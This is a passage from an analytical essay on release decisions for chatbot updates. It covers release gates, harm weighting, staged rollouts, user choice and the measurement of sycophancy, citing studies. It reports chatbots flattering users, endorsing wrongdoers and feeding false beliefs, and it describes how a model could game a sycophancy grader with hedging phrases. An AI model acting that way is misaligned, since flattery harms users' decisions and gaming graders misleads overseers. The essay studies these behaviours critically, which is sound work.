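A fixed limit is also easier for outsiders to check. If a company publishes a maximum flattery rate and later its test results, anyone can see whether it kept to the limit. If the company says only that it weighed the evidence and decided to launch, outsiders cannot tell whether it judged the evidence carefully or engaged in wishful thinking.

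Companies under pressure to launch can break or weaken voluntary rules, just as they can ignore warnings. Adler writes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to break promises to publish safety tests before major launches, and that Anthropic softened its commitments to make them easier to meet. This is why he thinks laws may be needed.

### What a gate adds to good measurement

An invented example can separate the effect of measuring a harm from the effect of having a gate. Suppose a model's true value is *B* − 2*H*, where *B* is its benefit to users and *H* is the harm it does. Users like the harmful behaviour, so the company's user metric is *B* + 0.5*H*. The company currently uses Model A and compares each of the other three models with it.

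| Model | *B* | *H* | User metric (*B* + 0.5*H*) | User metric minus *H* | True value (*B* − 2*H*) | Gate at *H* ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | passes |
| B | 9 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 1 | blocked |
| C | 16 | 4 | 18 | 14 | 8 | blocked |
| D | 20 | 2 | 21 | 19 | 16 | blocked |

If the company goes by the user metric alone, it ships model B, which scores 11 to model A's 10 but is worth a tenth as much. This is roughly what happened with HH.

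Now suppose the company measures harm separately and subtracts it from the score with a weight of 1. Model B's score drops to 7 and the company rejects it, without any gate. But model C still scores 14 and gets released, although its true value of 8 is lower than A's. The weight was too small. The user metric adds half a point for each unit of harm, so subtracting one point leaves a net penalty of only half a point, while each unit lowers a model's true value by two points.

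Separate measurement therefore prevents the worst mistake. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) provides a small real example, a release gate that checked an application built on a language model against five separate scores over 38 runs. The gate caught two severe failures, both because the score for how well citations supported the answers was 50%, below the minimum of 80%. Without that score, the gate would have let both through. Two failures are a very small sample, but they illustrate that a gate can miss severe failures if it lacks the right score.

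A company needs a gate because nobody knows the right weight to put on harm, such as how many pleasant conversations make up for one ruined friendship. In the example the right weight is 2.5, so a company that knew it would subtract 2.5*H*, reject B and C, and ship D without needing a gate. Any weight between 2 and 5.5 would lead to the same decisions.

Researchers who train robots met the same difficulty. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for specifying safety separately from performance, as a constraint. The designer sets a limit on the expected amount of unsafe behaviour and asks for the best performance within it. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for danger from the reward, but cannot know in advance what size of penalty will make the robot as safe as desired. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns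 to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) uses a self-driving car as its example. Suppose the car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. Model C is like that car, because its large benefit offsets its harm. The paper's solution is to choose an acceptable collision rate and keep raising the fine during training until the car meets it. A release gate is cruder, because it comes after training and can only accept or reject a finished model. The company can retrain a rejected model, but that delays the release.

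In the example, a gate at *H* ≤ 1 blocks both B and C without anyone knowing the right weight. It also limits how bad a mistake can get. A model's true value equals its user metric minus 2.5*H*, so a model that passes the gate and beats A's metric of 10 has a true value above 7.5. Without the gate, the true value has no minimum, because a sufficiently flattering model could win on the metric while doing any amount of harm.

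The gate also blocks model D, which does some harm but is worth 16. The company loses 6 points of value by blocking D and gains only 2 by blocking C. If the company already subtracts harm with a weight of 1, adding the gate increases total value only when candidates like C are more than three times as common as candidates like D.

That calculation assumes that 2 is the right weight for each unit of harm. If the right weight is more than 5, model D is also worse than A, and the gate correctly blocks all three. The case for a gate is therefore strongest for harms that might be far worse than they look, such as a small push toward suicide, and weakest for harms whose severity people can estimate reasonably well. A looser limit of *H* ≤ 2 would have let D through while still blocking B and C, but the company would have had to choose that limit before it saw the candidates.

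## The case for weighing, monitoring or user choice instead

Opponents of a hard gate can accept that ratings and A/B tests missed HH's flattery. A company could instead measure the harm and weigh it against the model's benefits, release the model to a few people first and withdraw it if problems appear, or let adults choose how warm a chatbot they want. OpenAI and its executives have argued for versions of all three, and they have a commercial interest in releasing models. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had no such interest, and many of them argued for user choice.

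### Measuring a hidden harm and weighing it

Patients cannot feel the radiation from an X-ray, so asking them how the scan went would not reveal it. Hospitals still use X-rays, but they control the dose and compare its risk with the value of the diagnosis.

Supporters of weighing apply the same reasoning to chatbots. They argue that a harm should count according to how bad it is, whether or not an A/B test detects it. If a company's metrics miss flattery, it needs one that detects it. The company can then count flattery against a model as it counts slow answers or factual errors. A rule that blocked release over flattery would also require a way to detect it.

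OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early 2025, comes close to this view. In it, OpenAI promises "continuous calibration of risks and benefits" and anticipates models whose risks are "unacceptable even relative to benefits", which implies that it normally compares the two. After HH, OpenAI developed a sycophancy score and used it as a reward signal when training GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sometimes sycophantic, though less so than GPT-4o, and OpenAI released it.

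A model should probably offer some warmth and validation. A widower who asks whether it is normal to keep laying two places at the table needs some reassurance. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that a more personal ChatGPT can help people with work, creative expression, health and emotional support. One reader commented that it had helped them recover from psychological abuse and had strengthened their relationships. That is one person's account, but a company that counted only the harm would overlook people who benefit in this way.

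Warmth may not require much sycophancy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the two come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). If so, a developer could reduce flattery and keep most of the comfort.

Blocking an update can also make people less safe, because they keep using the old version. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models in 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Each conversation was run five times per model, and another language model scored the replies from 1 to 10. Average scores for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini, but scores for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, and from 9.68 to 7.64 in the panic attack conversations.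 A rule against any decline in advice safety would have blocked GPT-5-mini and kept people on a model that was worse at recognising crises.

Those scores also show a danger of weighing. Keeman and Keeman combined six scores into a total, with 30% of the weight on crisis detection and 20% on advice safety. The totals for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were 9.07 and 9.20, too close to tell apart statistically, so anyone who looked only at the total would have missed both changes. They used their own firm's scoring tool, and other graders might score the conversations differently.

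A company that weighs expected benefits against expected harms can still act on its testers' hunches. Suppose a good update is worth 1 point and a harmful one is worth −5. If testers who object are right one time in three, launching over their objection has an expected value of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 5 = −1, so the company should hold the update back. If they are right one time in ten, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, and it should launch. The break-even point is one in six. On this view, a fair estimate of how often its testers were right would have been enough for OpenAI to stop HH, without a new kind of rule.

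An advocate of a gate would reply that the weight of 5 is a guess, and that a team eager to launch will guess low. In the earlier example of models A to D, a fairly wide range of weights gave the right decisions, so a rough guess may be good enough. But that example used invented numbers, and nobody knows how wide the range is for a real model.

### Safe completions as a parallel

OpenAI has already replaced an all-or-nothing rule with graded scoring when training its models to answer risky requests. It used to train them either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this failed. Two prompts asked the company's o3 model for the same details of how to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering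 problem and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

Their new method, safe completion, scores the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and its reward is *h* × *s*. With made-up scores, full instructions for something dangerous might get 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and an answer that leaves out the dangerous details but explains the safety rules 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training would then favour the third answer. A minor breach of the rules lowers the reward but doesn't reduce it to zero.

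The team trained two models that differed only in whether they used safe completion or refusal training. Human reviewers rated the two about equally safe (0.90 for safe completion and 0.87 for refusal training, out of 1). They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Safe completion may also make the remaining failures less severe. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. Those two models differed in other ways too, so safe completion may not explain the whole gap.

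The comparison gives some support to weighing these harms against a model's benefits. Flat refusals made the model less helpful and no safer, and automatically blocking releases might similarly keep good models from users without making them safer.

But safe completion still includes a hard gate. The reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. OpenAI's policy also still requires the model to refuse people who clearly state that they want to cause harm. Because the method blocks severe harm and weighs only milder harm, it is a poor argument against having any gate.

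It also needs a grader that can recognise harm in the answer, which is easier with bomb-making instructions than with a reply telling a woman that her furious email to her sister is brave. A grader might well give that reply full marks for safety, because the damage comes only when she sends the email.

The parallel is weaker still for the release decision. A model can leave the dangerous details out of an answer, but a company cannot remove flattery from a finished model as easily. It can retrain the model, which takes time, or limit how many people get it.

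### Releasing in stages and rolling back

Some faults appear only when many people use a model for their own purposes. In its review of HH, OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and said that real use helps it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. Under its broader approach, which it calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, studies how people use it, and improves the safeguards. In its statement of principles, OpenAI argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

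If that is right, noticing faults quickly may protect more people than testing for longer. Another month of testing HH on the same prompts would probably have found nothing, but the public noticed its flattery on the first day.

After HH, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it directly. An A/B test might record only a thumbs-up, but a volunteer can write that the model praised a plainly bad idea. Volunteers probably resemble the vocal users who complained about HH, so they would be good at catching that kind of fault. They are less likely to include someone in early mania, and a short trial would end before anyone became dependent.

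In a gradual rollout, the company might give the new version to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, and look for trouble before each increase. How much this helps depends on how the company detects faults. Suppose it notices a fault only after 1,000 complaints, and gets one complaint for every 10,000 people who use the model for a day. It then needs 10 million user-days to notice the fault, whether it releases the model to everyone or to 1% of users, but the smaller release takes 100 times as long to reach that total.

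The benefit of a smaller release comes after the first complaints arrive. If only 1% of users had been on HH, a hundredth as many people would have been using it in the days between those complaints and the end of the rollback.

A rollback trigger shortens the delay. Before launch, the company might decide to restore the old version automatically if graders find flattery in more than 5% of a sample of real replies. OpenAI's review mentions no such trigger for HH, which the company withdrew on its staff's judgement. A trigger is much like a hard gate that operates after release, so it also needs a measurement that can detect the harm. It also needs a sound version to restore, and it is not clear that GG was sound.

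A company can also correct a fault without withdrawing the model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it would move some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). By November, the company was also searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents whose children said they planned to hurt themselves, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. These measures act on the few conversations that are going wrong, whereas blocking the release keeps the model from everyone.

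### Harm that a rollback misses

Rolling back HH worked quickly because people disliked its flattery and said so. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced that he is a prophet probably won't complain. The complaint rate in the calculation above may be close to zero for such a harm, so the model could accumulate a huge number of user-days before anyone noticed. Emotional reliance may take weeks to develop, by which time a gradual rollout might have reached everyone. Restoring an old version also can't undo harms such as a death.

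Some of these harms could have been found without releasing a product. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

Before HH, Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported outside criticism of iterative deployment. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought it works best when a company releases models very often and changes each one only slightly. HH looked like such a case because OpenAI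 had expected a fairly subtle update. The change turned out not to be subtle, and OpenAI concluded that no launch is really small.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accepted releasing a model in stages. He defended the company's gradual release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, when it shared lessons at each step. But he objected to a burden of proof that required overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

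His point applies to chatbot updates too. If staff must show that a model is not harming the first 1% of users before it goes to 5%, each stage blocks the release until they do. But if the rollout continues unless somebody proves harm, a model whose harms are slow or hard to notice will reach all users.

### Letting adults choose

Advocates of user choice object that blocking a release lets a company decide what is good for adults in their private conversations. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, when people were falling in love with chatbots on Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought supplying Replika was risky, while others thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

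Sam Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that people should be able to use OpenAI's tools as they wish "within very broad bounds of safety". For example, ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. He called this principle "treat our adult users like adults", and said it should extend as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom.

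On 14 October, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax restrictions it had introduced because of mental health concerns. He wrote that they had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (PinkNews, *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss*, 2025). When critics attacked his plan to allow erotica, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025). He added that the company would help users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". But it would treat people in a mental health crisis "very differently" from others (Storyboard18, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*, 2025).

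Altman's complaint is partly that the restrictions were disproportionate. They affected nearly everyone, whereas OpenAI had estimated, according to Axios, that 0.15% of users a week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The vulnerable group may be much larger, though. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among those most at risk, and studies suggest that such people could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

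In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a warmer default and a menu of personalities including professional, friendly, candid, quirky and cynical. Simo argued that no single default could suit more than 800 million people. She also saw a limit to giving people what they ask for. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, which would be a bad idea.

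Her example suggests a compromise in which a company lets users choose how friendly or formal a model sounds, but still refuses to release one that flatters them into bad decisions. This works only if OpenAI is right that it can separate warmth from sycophancy. If the two are hard to separate, users who choose a warm model will also get a more sycophantic one.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought the old model back for paying users within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

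In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai argues that the forced switch turned private complaints into a protest about rights. The evidence for this is a correlation in how people wrote, and all the posts came from only 381 accounts.

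Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29% mentioned users' rights or fair treatment. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, and 20% for more control over which model people used. Wu sorted the posts with a language model and has so far checked its reliability only for the reasons, on 200 posts, so the percentages are rough.

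Access lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer versions now offered more warmth and more control over tone. Given ChatGPT's user numbers, 0.1% could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o. Some fans tried to build their own versions before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

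Outside developers could still use GPT-4o after that date, but they lost the version people had campaigned for. Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the version that followed ChatGPT's updates, which left a fixed version from November 2024 as the newest one available.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o mainly because few people were using it. Its announcement did not give harm as a reason, though in November a member of its technical staff had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" in a post he later deleted. To settle the argument about choice, the company could have published what it knew about the model's risks and let adults decide whether to use it.

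The campaign is good evidence that GPT-4o mattered to people, but it cannot show whether the model was good for them, because both people who had benefited from it and people who had become unhealthily dependent on it would have protested.

### When consent is weak

Choosing a model is not informed consent if the buyer cannot see its flaws. Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy between GPT-4o and the newer models, although users had complained that the newer ones were cold. The differences they found were in safety. In one scripted conversation in which a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Somebody who picked GPT-4o for its warmth could not have known this.

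A company could fix part of that problem by publishing each model's scores next to its name. An adult in good health could then accept a known risk, as people do when they take up climbing. A warning helps much less when the harm affects the judgement a person needs to act on it. The student who sees messages in number plates may read that a model tends to encourage delusions and conclude that the warning is meant for other people. Flattery can have a similar but milder effect, since Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the chatbot that took their side as objective.

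Altman accepts that the argument does not extend to minors. In his September post, he put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and said ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide, even in fiction. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from how they used the product, and give them the under-18 version if it was unsure. By January 2026, OpenAI had introduced this system in most markets.

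The system will still mistake some teenagers for adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the businessman Mark Cuban doubted OpenAI could screen out children well enough, and that he said nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots might be for young adults. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets the model the company offers to adults, so that model's safety matters for children too.

Users also cannot consent for anyone else. A man may knowingly choose a chatbot that always takes his side, but his wife has not agreed to be affected by the advice it gives him about their marriage.

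## Whether A/B tests can be made to detect harm that users like

Hard gates, weighted tradeoffs and rollback triggers all require measuring the harm. An A/B test could in principle measure harm that users like, because the company can compare the two groups of users on anything it can record, including how often the model flatters people or how many of them regret its advice a month later. In practice, companies have relied mostly on ratings and usage. How much that matters depends on how often users approve of something that harms them and on whether other measures work any better.

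### How often approval and harm part ways

Cheng and colleagues ran two other experiments besides the live-chat one, in which people preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise. In these two, 1,605 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a single reply about the dispute. Participants who read an approving reply rated themselves 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other than those who read a disapproving reply, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. The live-chat effects were smaller, but are probably the better guide to ordinary use because those participants were discussing their own lives. In all three experiments, participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% better.

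Commercial models endorse users' actions about as often as the approving chatbot did. The team gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The disapproving chatbot was less realistic. Cheng and colleagues instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated it lower because they felt scolded. A neutral chatbot might not have solved this problem, because the team found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The team also excluded 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited for the live chats, mostly or entirely because these people could not recall a conflict like the study's examples.

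Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same pattern in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They could not observe harm directly, so they measured "disempowerment potential", which is the potential for a conversation to lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential for false beliefs in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

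The team also classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them, then came back and said they regretted it. In conversations with signs of this kind, the rate of thumbs-up fell below average. But when users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, they still rated the conversation above average.

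This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. People choose whether to leave a rating, and Anthropic warns that those who do may be unusual. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was within one severity level of human judgement more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Still, the pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise only because people who talk about relationships give more thumbs-up than people who write code.

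Later experiments have been more mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had not. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Session after session, the sycophantic group found their chatbot more helpful than the neutral group found theirs. But the sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

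That difference is small, and the team had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. They found no significant change in how much time people spent with others or in their intellectual humility. In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral chatbot. Blaming somebody else is a different outcome from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that disapproval may account for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues measured.

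The clearest contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made their choices slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

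A version instructed to flatter more weakened the benefit, though it did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Users rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, so a company that went by ratings would have picked the better model. Flattery may have been less welcome because few of these decisions involve a person's pride the way a quarrel with a sister does.

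*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default version of a model with one told to put accuracy first and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. In policy discussions with 200 people, the accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, but people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default.

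If that holds more widely, ratings would tend to fall when an update made a model less sycophantic, and might not change when an update made it more so. Users did prefer HH to its predecessor, so approval could still rise in April 2025, although they may have liked HH for reasons other than its sycophancy. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or just its tone. They also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions, or in the quality of emails that another 198 people wrote with the chatbots' feedback. Their results therefore clearly show that people approved less of the accurate version, but not that the other versions caused harm.

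Users seem most likely to approve of harmful responses when they discuss a personal conflict or when the conversation feeds a false belief. None of these studies shows how often an update that wins its A/B test is worse for users than the version it replaces. The experiments compared chatbots that researchers had instructed to behave very differently, while successive versions of a commercial model may differ only a little. Companies could review their past A/B tests to find out how often this happens, but none seems to have published such a review.

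### Usage as a measure of harm

OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long trial in which they randomly assigned people to different conditions. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a paper on simulated students, reports that heavier use in the trial was associated with more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, but that the assigned conditions made no significant difference.

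The researchers could randomise those conditions, but participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of them become heavy users because they have nobody else to talk to, as do one in ten of the other 800 for other reasons. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 (12%) of the 820 light users. A survey would find heavy users far more likely to be lonely even if the chatbot had not affected anyone.

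Following people for a month only partly helps researchers tell whether a chatbot makes them lonelier. Researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start, but somebody whose marriage breaks up in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. The chatbot might instead be causing the loneliness, or both could be true of the same person.

To find out whether a product harms users who like it, a company would have to change how much people use it. It could offer a random half of its users a daily time limit, then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. The comparison would need to include people who turned the limit down, because those who accept are probably already more worried about their use.

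An ordinary A/B test avoids part of this problem, because it can show that the new version made people return more often. But it doesn't show why. They may be getting better help with their work, or they may be talking to the model instead of calling their friends.

Usage can also stay about the same while a model's behaviour changes greatly. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, the average conversation lasted between 3.3 and 3.6 exchanges with every version, including the one that abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues scheduled the same number of sessions for each chatbot, so the lower social satisfaction in their sycophantic group probably came from what the chatbot wrote rather than how often people used it. Frequent use is not always a sign of vulnerability. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly benefited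 more from the chatbot's advice, in that it moved them further from their initial leanings.

A rise in usage is a reason to look more closely at a new version. The company might check whether the rise comes from most people returning slightly more often or from a few talking to the model all night, and what the extra conversations are about.

### Grading the conversations

Before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests for sycophancy. GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. In offline evaluation, it scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145.

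The April test of HH was the same kind of experiment, and users preferred HH. By August, OpenAI was measuring a different outcome. An A/B test can detect flattery that users enjoy if someone grades the replies for flattery.

OpenAI called the results preliminary and published only the relative change. If GPT-4o had flattered people in 10% of its replies, a 69% fall would leave about 3%, but if it had done so in 60%, the fall would leave about 19%. The system card reports that human reviewers agreed 75% of the time with the software that graded factual accuracy, but it gives no such figure for the sycophancy grader.

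Rewarding a low sycophancy score in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, is a sensible way to reduce flattery. But a later test is less convincing if it uses the same grader, or one that misses similar kinds of flattery, because training may have taught the model to avoid only the kinds that the grader detects.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the old version's flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of its other replies. In the first row below, the new version flatters less often. In the second, it flatters just as often but more subtly, so the grader catches only 20% of its flattering replies.

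| Real flattery, old → new | Share the grader catches, old → new | Measured flattery, old → new | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 3% | 80% → 80% | 12.5% → 7.3% | 42% |
| 10% → 10% | 80% → 20% | 12.5% → 6.5% | 48% |

The model that has not improved gets the better result because false alarms hide part of the other model's real improvement, while undetected flattery makes the unimproved model look better than it is. A company can guard against this by having people grade a sample of replies from both models without telling them which model wrote each reply.

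Kirgis and colleagues found a threefold difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, close to the reduction OpenAI reported, which gives OpenAI's figures some independent support. Kirgis and colleagues used human graders, so GPT-5 had probably not just learned to score well with OpenAI's grader.

Subtle cases are hard for graders in general. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to label replies and checked its labels against people's. The model reliably distinguished open approval from open disapproval, but not implied approval from neutrality. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase like "but you know best". A model could learn to add such a phrase without giving better advice.

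Graders also have to recognise when agreement is deserved. If a woman asks whether she was right to report her boss for stealing, a model that says yes may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a grader, SycoDrift, which first labels each claim the user makes, including whether it is valid and how much is at stake. The grader can then count agreement as sycophantic only where the claim needed correcting. This works best for facts and less well for disputes such as family quarrels, where the grader has only the user's side.

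A general score for answer quality is unlikely to be enough to detect harm that users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked without it. The reward model did better than raw thumbs ratings, which favoured disempowering conversations, but it would not have detected them.

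Asking users about flattery may work better than asking about honesty, since Cheng and colleagues' participants described the approving and disapproving chatbots as objective about equally often. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered questions about things like uncritical agreement and grovelling, and they rated highly sycophantic chatbots an average of 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. That is a very large gap for a psychology experiment. Users may well notice that a chatbot agrees with everything and still like it, so a company could learn something by asking whether the chatbot ever disagreed with them. However, the chatbots in that study were designed to differ a lot, and people might not notice the smaller change between two updates.

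### Flattery as a guardrail metric

A company that has a reasonable grader can make flattery a guardrail metric, as Spotify does with podcast minutes. Suppose 5% of the current version's replies are flattering, and the company will accept a rise of at most one percentage point. If the new version is no more flattering, a service with hundreds of millions of users would need to grade only about 6,000 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version is within the limit.

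Personal advice should have its own guardrail for flattery, because an average over all conversations can hide a large increase there. If personal advice makes up 5% of conversations and the share of those with flattery doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point and the new version passes. The evidence of harm is also strongest for personal advice, whereas Naveed and Fain found that large differences in sycophancy made no detectable difference to people's emails.

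Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss small increases that add up. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates had added just under a point of flattery, all five could have passed while the total rose by nearly five points. Comparing every version with a fixed reference version would prevent that, but it would not show whether the reference itself was acceptable. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default model agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of questions where 50% would have been neutral.

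OpenAI's A/B measurement sampled individual replies, so it could miss harms that build up over a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations that could lead to false beliefs escalated. The user would offer a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would come back with a bigger one. Each reply might look only mildly indulgent alone. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns like this. A company can instead grade entire conversations, or several weeks of one user's conversations, but that costs more and intrudes further on privacy.

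### Asking people later

A later survey could detect regret that comes after the rating. If, a few weeks after the A/B test, the company asked both groups how things had turned out, the woman who sent her sister the furious email might no longer give the model a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest this, since people who came back regretting a message gave lower ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is close to a working example of such a survey. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot after each session, and the team found the drop in social satisfaction only because it also asked about the rest of their lives. The groups' social satisfaction differed by a fifth of a standard deviation. A company would need answers from about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. Two successive versions of a model will usually differ less than a sycophantic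 and a neutral chatbot. If the effect were a quarter as large, the company would need 16 times as many answers, or about 6,300 per group. If 5% of people replied, it would have to invite about 125,000 users per group, which would still be easy for a product as large as ChatGPT.

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the numbers. Ibrahim and colleagues paid people to finish, and about 16% of those with a chatbot still missed at least one session. An unpaid survey would lose far more. Somebody who is in hospital or has deleted the app in distress probably won't answer. If the new version puts more people in that position, the respondents in its group may look healthier than the group as a whole. The company should at least check whether the two groups reply at different rates.

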